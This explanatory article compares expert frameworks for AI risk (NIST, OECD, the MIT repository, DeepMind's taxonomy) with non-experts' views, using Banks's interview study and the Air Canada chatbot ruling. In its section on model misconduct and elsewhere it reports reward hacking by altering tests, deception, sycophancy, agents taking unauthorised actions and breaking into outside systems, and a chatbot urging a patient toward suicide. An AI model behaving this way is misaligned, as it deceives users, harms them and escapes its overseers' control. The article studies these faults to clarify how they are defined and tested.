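# What the public counts as bad behaviour by AI systems, and how experts define it

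## What is being compared?

Bad behaviour by an artificial intelligence (AI) system is something the system does that a person judges wrong, faulty or unwelcome. A chatbot may invent a legal precedent, answer a sad message with an insult, or fail to do its task. Researchers, standards bodies and AI companies have listed types of bad behaviour, largely so that they can test for them and count them. Far fewer researchers have asked the public what they would list. The experts' and the public's answers overlap, but comparing them requires a few distinctions that are often unclear in surveys.

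A non-expert is a person with no professional or research expertise in AI, whether or not they use it. A nurse who talks to a chatbot every evening and a retired man who has only read about chatbots are both non-experts. Non-experts may have different technologies in mind when they talk about AI. *Welcome to the Brave New World* (2025) reports two national US surveys of lay definitions of AI, meaning how people without training in the subject understand it. Workers asked about AI in the workplace stressed efficiency and automation, while the general public linked AI to a wide range of everyday technologies. A poll about "AI" may therefore collect opinions about several different things.

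An expert category is a class of bad AI behaviour, risk or harm, such as "misinformation", that researchers, companies or standards bodies define before anyone asks the public. To create bottom-up categories, a researcher collects what people said or wrote, groups similar remarks, and names the groups. Jaime Banks (2025) argues in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, an interview study of 28 non-experts, that most earlier work relied on categories fixed in advance. Bottom-up categories can include complaints that no expert thought to list, but they still depend on the analyst's judgement. A single analyst did the grouping in Banks's study, and another might have grouped some remarks differently.

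### Acts, uses, risks and harms

Suppose a pollster asks whether people worry about AI and false information. Four respondents could all say yes for different reasons. One got the wrong opening hours for a pharmacy from a chatbot, which is an act by an AI. Another is thinking of propagandists who write fake news with a chatbot, which is a use of AI by people. A third has encountered neither but expects trouble before the next election, so he is worried about a risk, meaning a possible harm. The fourth lost money by following a false answer, so she has suffered a harm, meaning damage already done.

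Only the pharmacy answer, as it stands, is a complaint about bad behaviour by an AI. People often distinguish between what an AI does and how people use it. Of Banks's 28 interviewees, 17 brought up problematic human uses of AI, and one remarked, "That's a people problem." Bad behaviour and harm also don't always occur together. If the woman who was given the wrong opening hours stays at home anyway, the AI has behaved badly but harmed nobody. If a translation program works so well that a translator loses her job, she is harmed, but it is hard to point to anything the program did wrong.

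Experts have worked hard to separate risk from harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, proposes definitions in *Name it to tame it*. An "AI incident" is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. The harm must be to health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that is only potentially harmful is an "AI hazard", and risk combines the probability of an event with the severity of its consequences. The definition of an incident covers both use and malfunction, so a fraudster's misuse of a chatbot and a chatbot's own error can both count. It also requires actual harm, so a chatbot that insults a user without injuring anyone seems to fall outside it.

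Other experts define an AI incident differently. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. Its working definition includes near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Under the OECD's wording, these look more like hazards.

### Two ways of being bad

Banks divides badness in AI into two classes. A system is functionally bad if it has stopped working, has glitches, or performs its task below par. It is morally bad if it breaks a moral norm. Banks deliberately keeps this second definition broad, so that it applies whether or not the machine has moral agency, the capacity to understand right and wrong and to act on purpose. Someone can call a chatbot's reply cruel without believing that the chatbot understands cruelty.

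Moral judgment includes several kinds of judgment. Banks borrows a scheme from the psychologist Bertram Malle, who distinguishes a bare negative reaction, a judgment that a norm forbids the act, a judgment that the act is immoral, and a judgment of who is to blame. A person may think a chatbot's reply immoral and still put all the blame on the company that runs it. A survey that asks only about blame would miss that the person thought the reply immoral.

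One event can be both a functional failure and a moral violation. If a chatbot returns nothing when a user asks for help, an engineer may see a failed response while the user sees a refusal to help, which is the kind of thing people condemn. Banks cites research in which people who perceived more of a mind in an AI also blamed it more for an error. People also differ in which violations they are sensitive to, so they may disagree about whether a fault is functional or moral.

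Psychologists who study moral badness often use moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Craig Joseph and Jesse Graham first proposed. In this theory, morality rests on several distinct values, and wrongs are sorted by the value they violate: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity or, in a later addition, liberty. People can judge the same act by different values. Suppose a teenager skips her grandmother's funeral to go to a concert. Her mother is hurt (care), her brother had to do her share of the preparations (fairness), her aunt says she let the family down (loyalty), her father had told her to come (authority), and a neighbour thinks she desecrated a solemn day (purity). A friend might object to anyone forcing her to attend (liberty). The theory has no separate foundation for honesty, which is awkward for the study of chatbots. Banks added dishonesty as a candidate when writing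 test scenarios.

Construal level is how abstractly a person thinks about something. For example, a person might think of moving house abstractly, as "starting a new life", or concretely, as packing boxes. According to construal level theory, people think more abstractly about things that are psychologically distant, meaning far off in time or space, unlikely, or concerning people unlike themselves. *Personal relevance affects the perceived immorality of politically-charged threats* describes the classic experiment, in which people who imagined moving next year favoured the "new life" description more than people who imagined moving tomorrow. *Judging near and distant virtue and vice* (Eyal, Liberman and Trope, 2008) reported that people judge distant wrongs more severely than near ones, because they apply principles to the distant case and notice circumstances in the near one. If that holds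 for AI, the public might condemn "AI that deceives people" in general but forgive deception by the chatbot on their phone.

But the evidence for the theory has weakened. In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025) tested it on 11,775 participants in 78 laboratories. Distance in time made people's descriptions 0.08 standard deviations more abstract, compared with 0.92 in the original experiment. For distance in space, the effect was 0.04, compared with 0.55. Unlikelihood made almost no difference. Social distance made descriptions less abstract, the opposite of what the theory predicts, but this effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for some answer options being more pleasant than others. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a separate project, repeated 20 published studies with larger samples, and 19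 failed to replicate.

*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* argues that many participants in the large replication were inattentive, that translations had lost the meaning of the materials, and that some of the manipulations were weak or confusing. It also reports a new study that did find an effect of time. Results on moral judgment are mixed. In *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*, Žeželj and Jokić (2014) found no systematic effect of distance in time, but their result for social distance agreed with the original.

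Most of this need not undermine Banks's study. Banks began with general questions about AI and ended with concrete scenarios, so readers can see any difference between the answers even if the theory is wrong. But at present the theory is not a safe basis for explaining that difference, or for predicting that people will judge remote wrongs by AI more harshly than near ones.

### One wrong answer, several faults

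On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the airline's rule that such requests were not accepted after the journey. Moffatt booked at the full fare, applied within the week, and spent months exchanging emails with the airline without getting the difference refunded.

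In February 2024, the Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of 812.02 (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024). The tribunal hears small claims in British Columbia and, as Business Law Today points out, is not a court.

The pollster's question combined four things that are easy to separate in this case. The act was the false reply. The use was the airline's decision to let a chatbot answer customers' questions about fares. The harm was the overpayment, and the risk was that the next bereaved customer would get the same reply before the airline corrected it. It is harder to decide what to call the fault.

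According to the ruling, Moffatt said that the chatbot had given advice, that Moffatt had relied on it and would not otherwise have flown at the last minute, and that the airline should refund the difference. The ruling contains no accusation of lying; journalists introduced that word. Among the headlines collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 639*, The Register said the chatbot lied, Ars Technica that it invented a policy, the BBC that it gave bad advice, and the Washington Post that it promised a discount. These charges differ because a lie ordinarily requires an intention to deceive, while bad advice can be an honest mistake. Making a promise is not a fault unless someone fails to keep it, and in this case the airline failed to keep it.

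An engineer would begin with the mismatch between the reply and the policy page. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising, defines accuracy as closeness to the value accepted as true, and validity as meeting the requirements of an intended use. By these definitions, the reply was inaccurate and the system was to that extent not valid. This is functional badness, which does not depend on the customer's grief.

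The engineer would also want to know what caused the false reply, which the ruling does not identify. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it ran. The reply in Moffatt's screenshot could have come from a scripted program with an outdated line or from a language model that composed a false sentence. *New sources of inaccuracy* nonetheless counts the case among AI hallucinations, meaning false or invented output presented as fact. The reply was false, but "hallucination" usually implies that a generative model made something up, and nobody established that in this case.

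People who compile lists of risks mostly call the case "misinformation". In the AI Incident Database, a machine classified it under a taxonomy from MIT as "false or misleading information", with the AI as the main cause and the outcome unintentional. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* (2025), an entry in a software-security organisation's list of risks from language models, gives the case as an example of factual inaccuracy. The OECD monitor's entry, *Air Canada Ordered to Compensate Passenger Misled by Chatbot's Incorrect Fare Advice* (2024), labels it an incident rather than a hazard because the customer lost money, and lists the harm as economic and reputational. The entry's text is AI-generated, and the OECD does not present it as its official view.

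Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for the tribunal, instead found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it had negligently made an untrue, inaccurate or misleading statement, and that he had reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate. The airline objected that the correct rule was on another page of its site, but Rivers answered that a customer had no reason to know which page to trust.

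Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers wrote that this amounted to claiming the chatbot was a separate legal entity, a phrase that accounts of the case often attribute to the airline. Rivers called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just a part of the website. So the AI is the cause of the error under the taxonomy, while the airline is legally at fault. These findings are compatible because cause and responsibility are separate questions, but a survey that asked only "whose fault was it?" would get both answers.

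### Where the categories do their work

How testers categorise a fault affects what they look for. A tester who thinks of the Air Canada fault as inaccuracy will compare the chatbot's replies with the airline's policies. NIST advises that test questions represent the conditions of expected use, which in this case would include bereaved customers asking about journeys they have already made. A tester who started from Moffatt's complaint would also check whether the airline's staff honour what the chatbot has told a customer, which an accuracy score would not measure.

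Reporting depends on definitions in the same way. A second customer might have received the same false reply but followed the link, read the policy and paid knowing the reply was wrong. Under a scheme that records only actual harm, Moffatt's case is an incident and the second customer's is not, although the chatbot did the same thing to both. A scheme that includes near misses would arguably count both cases. This matters because companies and public bodies use incident reports to repair systems, spot new risks and judge whether safeguards work, and insurers can use them to estimate risks when setting premiums.

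The OECD expects policymakers to write better regulations once they know the types and frequencies of AI incidents, but someone must first define those types. AI experts and policymakers deliberated for more than 18 months over the OECD's own definitions, with good reason, because regulators in different countries need to count the same things. A customer's complaint that a chatbot was rude or merely useless would probably not qualify as an incident, so it would not appear in those counts.

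## How do experts define and sort bad AI behaviour?

Experts use different approaches to decide what counts as bad AI behaviour, including whether an insult or a useless answer does. Engineers who write standards start with the qualities of a good system and treat any shortfall as bad behaviour. Researchers who compile taxonomies (ordered lists of risks) start with the damage AI might do. Safety researchers, many of whom work for the companies that build AI models, look for particular kinds of misconduct, such as cheating on a task or misleading the person who set it.

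### Falling short of a standard

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, after collecting public comments on earlier drafts. It is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI, and it describes a trustworthy system by seven characteristics:

- Valid and reliable: the system does what its intended use requires, and goes on doing so under the conditions of that use.
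- Safe: it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.
- Secure and resilient: it withstands attacks and unexpected events, or recovers from them.
- Accountable and transparent: people can find out what the system did, and someone answers for it.
- Explainable and interpretable: people can learn how the system produced an output and what the output means in context.
- Privacy-enhanced: it protects personal information and people's control over it.
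- Fair, with harmful bias managed: it does not discriminate, and its makers look for bias in the data, the program and their own decisions.

Under this approach, a system behaves badly when one of these characteristics falls below the level its users need. NIST lets each organisation set that level, because an error rate that is acceptable in film recommendations could kill people in drug dose calculations. The characteristics can also conflict. For example, techniques that protect privacy may make a system less accurate when data are scarce.

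Banks cites the NIST list as a formal account of functional badness, and most of it fits that description. Fairness and privacy fit less well, since people who feel cheated or spied on are usually making a moral complaint. The list also has no obvious place for cruelty. A chatbot that insults a grieving user may be accurate and secure, and may treat all users the same way. An assessor using the list could object on safety grounds if the insult damaged the user's health, but not simply because it was unkind.

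### Predicting what could go wrong

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. In *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models*, a team of 23 at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind tried to list everything such models might do wrong (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022). They held workshops at which DeepMind researchers discussed problems they had seen or expected. To fill the gaps, the team then read widely in computer science, philosophy, political science, gender studies, policy papers and news reports.

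They sorted the results into six areas. Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion covers stereotypes, abuse, and worse performance in some languages and dialects. Information hazards are true statements that cause harm, as when a model repeats a private phone number from its training text. Misinformation harms come from false or poor information that the user did not ask for. Malicious uses include disinformation and fraud. Human-computer interaction harms arise mainly when people treat a chatbot somewhat like a person and trust it too much. Environmental and socioeconomic harms include energy use, lost jobs and artists' lost income.

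Weidinger and colleagues also explain what causes many of the risks. A language model estimates how likely a sentence is, but a likely sentence can be false. "Birds can fly" and "birds cannot fly" are nearly the same string of words. They argue that training a model only on true statements would not solve this, because the truth of a sentence such as "I like you" depends on who says it and when. They give the example of medical practitioners who tested a chatbot built on the language model GPT-3 by asking whether an invented patient should kill themselves. It replied, "I think you should." The taxonomy classes this as material harm from false or poor information, though many people would probably use a stronger term.

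The paper gives a total of 21 risks, but only 20 have their own headings. Ten of these are "anticipated" risks, which nobody had yet observed in language models but the team thought likely enough to deserve attention. They include fraud, help with writing malicious software, and chatbots that learn to exploit people's biases. The paper appeared in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT was released, so the team had to predict much of what ordinary users would later encounter. They did not interview users, but suggested interviews as a way to extend the list. They also left out risks that depend on a particular product, and referred readers elsewhere for the dangers of much more capable AI.

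### A list made from other lists

Other teams made their own lists, often using the same word for different problems. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) set out to combine these lists in *The AI Risk Repository*. Their searches in April 2024 and suggestions from experts produced 17,288 articles. Two reviewers screened titles and abstracts using software that learned from their choices and put the most promising articles first, so they could stop after 7,945. The team read 91 documents in full and kept 43.

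The MIT AI Risk Repository grew from about 770 categories of risk in August 2024 to more than 1,700 in December 2025, according to its *Repository Update* (2025). The journal version, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues' *The AI risk repository* (2026), gives a total of 1,725 risks from 74 taxonomies and frameworks.

The team copied each risk word for word from its source, then looked for an existing taxonomy that would cover as many as possible and chose Weidinger's. When risks did not fit, they revised the categories or added new ones, repeating the process until nearly every risk fit. The risks that did not fit at first mostly concerned failures and limitations of AI systems, security weaknesses, and races between developers that regulators fail to restrain. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that starting from an existing framework is quick but imposes a particular "lens". Starting from a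 list of customer complaints, for example, might have produced different categories.

The result is seven domains and 24 subdomains. The percentages below come from the 2025 edition, which covered 1,612 risks in 65 documents.

| Domain | Subdomains | Share of risks | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups | 15% | 70% |
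| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security weaknesses and attacks | 12% | 68% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; loss of a shared reality | 4% | 46% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance; cyberattacks and weapons; fraud and manipulation | 16% | 71% |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency | 7% | 49% |
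| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Concentrated power; inequality and worse jobs; devalued human work; competition between developers; failed governance; environmental harm | 19% | 76% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; interactions between several AI systems | 26% | 75% |

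These percentages measure how experts write about risk, not how often things go wrong. False or misleading information accounts for only 3% of the risks, yet 37% of the documents mention it. The two figures can differ because a document that lists ten types of hacking and mentions misinformation once adds ten risks to one subdomain and one to the other.

The 65 documents vary in quality and scope. Twenty-five did not describe their method in any detail, and only eight defined risk. On average, a document covered eight of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest covered 19, so someone who consulted only one document would usually miss most of what other experts consider a risk. All were in English, and the largest numbers came from the United States and the United Kingdom.

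The team also sorted the risks by cause. The documents attributed 41% to a decision or action by an AI system, 39% to humans, and the rest to other or unclear causes. So fewer than half of the risks are clearly about something an AI does. One domain covers misuse by criminals and governments, most of the socioeconomic domain concerns the effects of an industry, and AI welfare concerns harm that people might do to AI systems.

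Some recent lists rely less on foresight and more on actual incidents. Of the frameworks the repository's editors added in December 2025, one classifies 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI, and another draws on 135 incidents with chatbots and similar systems. But Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Move Fast and Mend Things* that experts' lists still lag behind the technology because compiling and updating them takes so long. They built an alternative from Reddit posts.

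### Misconduct by the model itself

Safety researchers study model behaviour that departs from what the model's makers or users wanted. They reason from how developers train models, and run experiments that give a model an opportunity to cheat or mislead. Much of this work falls under the repository's subdomain "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines this as systems acting against the goals of their designers or users, or against ethical standards.

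That definition names two ways in which developers can introduce such behaviour by accident. One is reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. For example, a model that is rewarded whenever the program it writes passes a set of tests may learn to alter the tests. The other is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended one. If every maze in training has its exit to the north, a system may learn to go north and fail when the exit is somewhere else. Neither fault requires the system to want anything in the human sense, although "pursuing its own goals" can sound as if it does.

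Deception roughly means causing someone to believe something false in a way that serves a goal, though experts disagree about whether it requires intent. Weidinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which two programs negotiated in ordinary language. The programs learned to deceive because it helped them reach their goals, although nobody had designed them to do so. At the time, Weidinger and colleagues listed deception of users only as an anticipated risk.

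Sycophancy means flattering users or agreeing with them at the expense of accuracy or good advice. A chatbot that praises a hopeless business plan is sycophantic even if every fact in its reply is correct. The word isn't in the names or definitions of the 24 subdomains. A person sorting risks could put sycophancy under misleading information, because the user comes away with a false belief, or under overreliance, because the user may come to depend on the praise.

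Unauthorised action has no subdomain of its own either. It has become more important with the spread of agents, AI systems that use software tools to take actions as well as answering in text. For example, an agent asked to free some space on a computer might do so by deleting the only backup of the family photographs, which its user never permitted. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had broken into outside organisations' computer systems during security evaluations. Under the MIT scheme, such an event could count as conflict with human goals, a dangerous capability or a lack of robustness, depending on why it happened.

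Developers report their tests for such behaviour in system cards, which they publish when they release a model. They also publish rules for how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* and Anthropic's constitution both include rules against deceiving or flattering users. A flattering answer breaks these rules even if the user ignores it.

The rules also rank the instructions a model receives. Broadly, the company's own rules come first, then the instructions of the business that has built a product on the model, then the user's. An airline could therefore tell its chatbot to discuss only flights. A passenger who is refused help with a visa form may call that bad behaviour, while the developer would say the model did as it should. Whether an action is authorised can therefore depend on instructions the user may never see.

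### How far the experts agree

Experts can share a list of categories and still disagree about which ones matter. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about the 24 subdomains. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

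Each expert rated the severity of risks only in areas they knew, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion US dollars in financial losses, or the global collapse of democracy. The experts first assumed that governments and organisations would carry on as before. These were the five risks with the highest average severity, on a scale from 1 to 5:

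| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competition between developers | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The averages are so close that the order means little. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. When they assumed that governments and organisations would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, only five stayed above 10%, though none fell below 5%.

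There are reasons to treat these probabilities cautiously. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Participants also rated the risks closest to their own work. "Catastrophe" could also mean very different things. The team first set the financial threshold at 10 billion dollars, but raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that each year. An expert who put the chance of catastrophe from false information at 13% may have been thinking of expensive fraud, while another may have been thinking of the end of democracy.

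All the experts, whatever their specialty, also chose the three risks that concerned them most. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation (22.1%), and loss of a shared reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). If everyone had picked at random, each risk would have appeared on 12.5% of the lists, so experts chose even the top concern only about twice as often as chance would predict.

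The two rankings also differ. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the concerns but twentieth in severity. People may worry more about risks outside their own field, or the severity scale may not have measured what bothers them about overreliance. A person who gradually stops thinking for herself suffers a real loss that is hard to express in deaths or dollars.

Experts did not always interpret the categories the same way. "Weapons and cyberattacks" refers to people using AI as a tool, while "dangerous capabilities" covers what a system can do, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong in both. Some participants rating AI welfare were unsure whether they were rating harm to AI systems or to humans, and Saeri and colleagues left those ratings out of their main charts.

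The experts agreed more about who would suffer and who should act. They rated AI users and people affected by AI as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk, but as minimally or moderately responsible for dealing with most of them. They assigned the main responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They still disagreed about the actors in between, such as companies that supply computing power. Better evidence could show how exposed such a company is, but it could not settle how much responsibility the company bears for what its customers do, because that is a question about values.

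These concerns have little to do with an AI's conduct, so they are a poor guide to what experts consider bad behaviour by AI. The leading concern is something people do with AI, the second is a change in who holds power, and the third, disinformation, is again a human use. AI pursuing its own goals, the subdomain closest to deliberate misconduct by an AI, was not among the top five on either measure, although its chance of catastrophe was still about 17% if nothing changed.

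### What a user cannot see

Users can easily recognise some of the conduct in these lists, such as abuse, a task left undone, or a false statement about their own town. They may not recognise a false statement about the correct dose of a medicine, and much of what experts look for is even harder to notice.

Discrimination can be hard to detect from a single case. A rejected job applicant sees one decision, but somebody has to compare many decisions to find out whether a program treats women worse than men. Weidinger and colleagues note that some stereotypes in language models can be detected only across multiple samples. In tests they cite, GPT-3 completed analogies by linking "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of cases, so a person who tried it once would most likely have missed this.

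Privacy violations can happen without the victim being present or ever having used an AI system. A model may reveal someone's phone number to a stranger, or a company may use the model to infer a person's religion or sexual orientation from their writing elsewhere. Security weaknesses are also hidden until someone exploits them.

Reward hacking can look like success. A user who asked for working software sees that the tests passed, and would have to read the code to learn that the model had changed the tests. An agent's unauthorised actions may appear only in a technical log. When several agents work together, the user may see only their final answer and not the messages between them.

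Deception and sycophancy raise a different difficulty, because they work best on people who do not notice them. Someone who receives warm praise for a business plan may think the chatbot has behaved well. A tester can submit the same plan twice, once as the user's own work and once as a rival's, to see whether the chatbot's assessment changes, but few users have any reason to do this.

Non-experts who leave hidden misconduct off their own lists would not necessarily approve of it, since they may never have had the chance to object. A researcher who wants to know what people think of hidden misconduct has to describe it to them, and the description may shape their answers. Comparing experts with non-experts is fairer for faults that people can see for themselves, because non-experts can name those without help.

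## What do non-experts call bad when asked in their own words?

Banks held hour-long video interviews with 28 adults, including a nurse, a homemaker, an engineer, a secretary and several designers. Some of them used language models and some did not. The interviews began with open questions, which let people name faults before they saw any examples, and ended with seven invented conversations in which a chatbot misbehaves. The answers to the open questions are closer to people's own words, but the invented conversations drew many more complaints and did more to shape the paper's conclusions.

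### How the interviews worked

Banks recruited volunteers through posts to online forums and social networks. They had to be at least 18 and speak enough English to express themselves, but they did not need to have used a language model, since people can form moral opinions about things they have only heard of. Banks then chose volunteers who differed in occupation, education and political views.

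In each interview, Banks first asked what language models are, how the participants used them, and what they thought of them in general. Banks then asked how these systems can be good and how they can be bad. Finally, participants looked at screenshots of the seven conversations and said what was happening in each, whether the AI's behaviour was good or bad, moral or immoral, and why.

Banks then sorted the negative remarks into themes, categories drawn from the remarks themselves. In the third phase, Banks included every complaint, even those unrelated to the wrong a conversation was meant to illustrate.

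The figures for each theme count mentions, not people, so someone who complains about errors three times adds three mentions. Banks also lists the participants behind each theme, so readers can count people instead, and the two counts sometimes give different rankings. The lists contain small mistakes. For example, two themes have three mentions each but four listed participants.

### What people mentioned first

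At the start, when participants explained what language models are and how they work, only six said anything negative, and just four of their concerns were about the AI itself. Each of these came up once: lost jobs, inaccurate information, the confident tone AI uses to deliver it, and what one participant called "bastardizing" source material by mixing it into the AI's own content.

People complained more when they described their own use. Inaccuracy and invasiveness came up most often, with six mentions each, from three and four people respectively. One designer asked a chatbot how to jump-start a car. The answer was worded very confidently, but it got the cable connections wrong and left out that one of the cars has to be running. An educator complained that Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, kept appearing uninvited in their daily work, and said, "It feels very needy."

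The designer's complaint is about a plain error, but Copilot was probably doing what Microsoft designed it to do. Banks observes the same about invasiveness in general, where the system works as intended and people still don't want it there. A tester who checked only whether Copilot's suggestions were correct would miss this complaint.

In answer to the third question, about language models in general, 14 people mentioned bad behaviour. They again complained about inaccuracy and unhelpful answers, but also about wider effects. Eight mentions were about what people lose to AI, such as jobs, investment, privacy or ownership of their work. Three were about energy and water, two about people becoming lazy or less able to think, and two about bias. These complaints were less often about something an AI does than about its makers, its users or the conditions around it.

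By this point seven participants had not named any bad behaviour by an AI. Banks calls them a third of the sample, though seven of 28 is a quarter. Six of the seven spoke English as a second language or had a non-Western accent or dialect. Banks suggests that they may have found it harder to express criticism in English, liked AI more, or felt they were supposed to be positive. The last explanation fits rather well, because all seven named something bad as soon as the interviewer asked for it. So if someone doesn't complain in an open interview, that is weak evidence that they have no complaints.

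### When the interviewer asked about bad behaviour

The direct question drew a much wider range of answers. Banks divided them into two classes by what the act harms. "Acts against reality" damage information or blur the line between real and unreal. "Acts against humans" damage people's welfare, their control over their lives, or their laws. The last column below counts the participants listed beside each theme.

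| Class | Theme | What people mentioned | Mentions | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against reality | Degrading information | Errors, hallucinations, deepfakes, hidden workings, poor data security | 25 | 14 |
| Against reality | Showing bias | Racism, insensitivity about religion, confirming users' biased beliefs, refusing political topics | 10 | 6 |
| Against reality | Inauthenticity | Social behaviour without feelings, acting without understanding the context | 8 | 5 |
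| Against humans | Degrading welfare | Making people lazy, causing suicide, taking jobs | 13 | 8 |
| Against humans | Degrading agency | Surveillance, escaping human control, being inescapable | 12 | 6 |
| Against humans | Performing poorly | Outages, repeated errors, answers nobody can use | 9 | 5 |
| Against humans | Illegal action | Breaching copyright, helping with crime | 4 | 4 |

According to the text, all but two participants named some bad behaviour when asked, but these lists include only 25 people. The three missing participants had all complained earlier in the interview, so all 28 named at least one fault before seeing any of the invented conversations.

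False information is the most common theme by either count, but it also covers data storage and security, so the half of participants it includes may not all have complained of inaccuracy. The theme of bias is similarly broad. Some people objected to racist answers, while another objected that chatbots refuse to discuss certain subjects, which this participant thought could amount to censorship. Making a chatbot more cautious might satisfy the first group and annoy the other participant.

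The division by victim is Banks's own and rests on a view of morality in which a wrong needs someone who does it and someone, or something, that suffers it. Reality cannot suffer in the usual sense, and participants didn't speak of it as a victim. Banks noticed that they often described a falsehood as bad without describing anyone it had hurt. Another analyst could have put a wrong answer about jumper cables among the acts against humans, since somebody might get a shock. Banks asks whether public talk about hallucination has made it seem bad in itself, so that people know about its effects but do not think of them first. The interviews cannot settle this, because nobody asked participants what made a false answer bad.

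### Seven invented conversations

Each conversation in the third phase depicts a different moral violation. Five come from moral foundations theory: harm, unfairness, subversion (defying authority), betrayal and degradation (violating purity). Banks added oppression and dishonesty because people often discuss AI in those terms. Banks based the plots on real events and earlier research, drawing on *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans* (Wilson, Stefanik and Shank, 2022) for harm, unfairness and betrayal. Participants knew that the conversations were not real, but the interviewer asked them to respond as if they were, as far as they could.

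| Violation | What the AI does | Judged it bad | Other verdicts reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degradation | Asked to help structure a paper, it recommends chaos and contradiction | 25 (89%) | None |
| Oppression | Asked for something relaxing to do, it locks a worker out of everything but work for 48 hours | 21 (75%) | 7 mixed |
| Unfairness | Offers another answer if the user wins a coin toss, then wins three times in a row | 20 (71%) | 6 mixed |
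| Subversion | Analyses the weather for a military advance, then goes over the user's head to superiors | 20 (71%) | 5 mixed |
| Harm | Asked for a confidence boost after a rough day, it suggests the user may be a flop | 16 (57%) | 3 mixed, 1 not a moral issue |
| Dishonesty | Plans a holiday in Hawaii with invented attractions | 15 (54%) | 9 mixed, 4 good |
| Betrayal | Gives a good answer, then reveals that it uses the chat history for profit | 6 (21%) | 15 mixed, 6 good |

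The betrayal verdicts add up to 27. The remaining person may be a participant Banks describes as neutral, on the grounds that AI reflects the society that produces it.

The percentages show how many participants called each act bad, but participants didn't rate how bad it was. A higher percentage for poor writing advice than for insulting someone who is already upset therefore doesn't mean that people think the advice is worse. The interviewer also asked whether the behaviour was good or bad, moral or immoral, in a single question, so participants who answered "bad" could have meant that the AI was cruel or merely that it was useless.

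**Degradation.** In this conversation the chatbot tells a writer that "logical consistency is a prison" and defends its advice when the writer objects. The connection with purity is loose, because psychologists who study purity usually ask about things like desecration or disgust, while Banks applies the idea to the decay of an AI's logic. Participants mostly complained that the AI was belligerent (36 mentions by 16 people) or that it hadn't done its job (27 mentions by 19 people). Eleven thought something was wrong with the system, such as a hack or poor training. Most participants were describing an obstinate or broken tool, which may explain why agreement was so high, since people with very different moral values can agree that a writing assistant should help with writing.

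**Harm.** The chatbot in this conversation starts with some constructive criticism, then suggests that the user may not be worth the company of others and that trying again may be pointless. One participant summed up the exchange as the user asking for a confidence boost and the AI replying, "Yeah, you're a schmuck. Get out." Twelve people said the AI had hurt the user, for instance by picking on someone who was already down. Ten complained that it had not given the encouragement the user asked for. Nine objected that the AI pretended to understand emotions when it has never had a bad day. This last complaint would apply even to a kind reply, and making the chatbot warmer might make the pretence worse. Some participants said the exchange was not necessarily a moral matter, because nobody should use an AI as a therapist.

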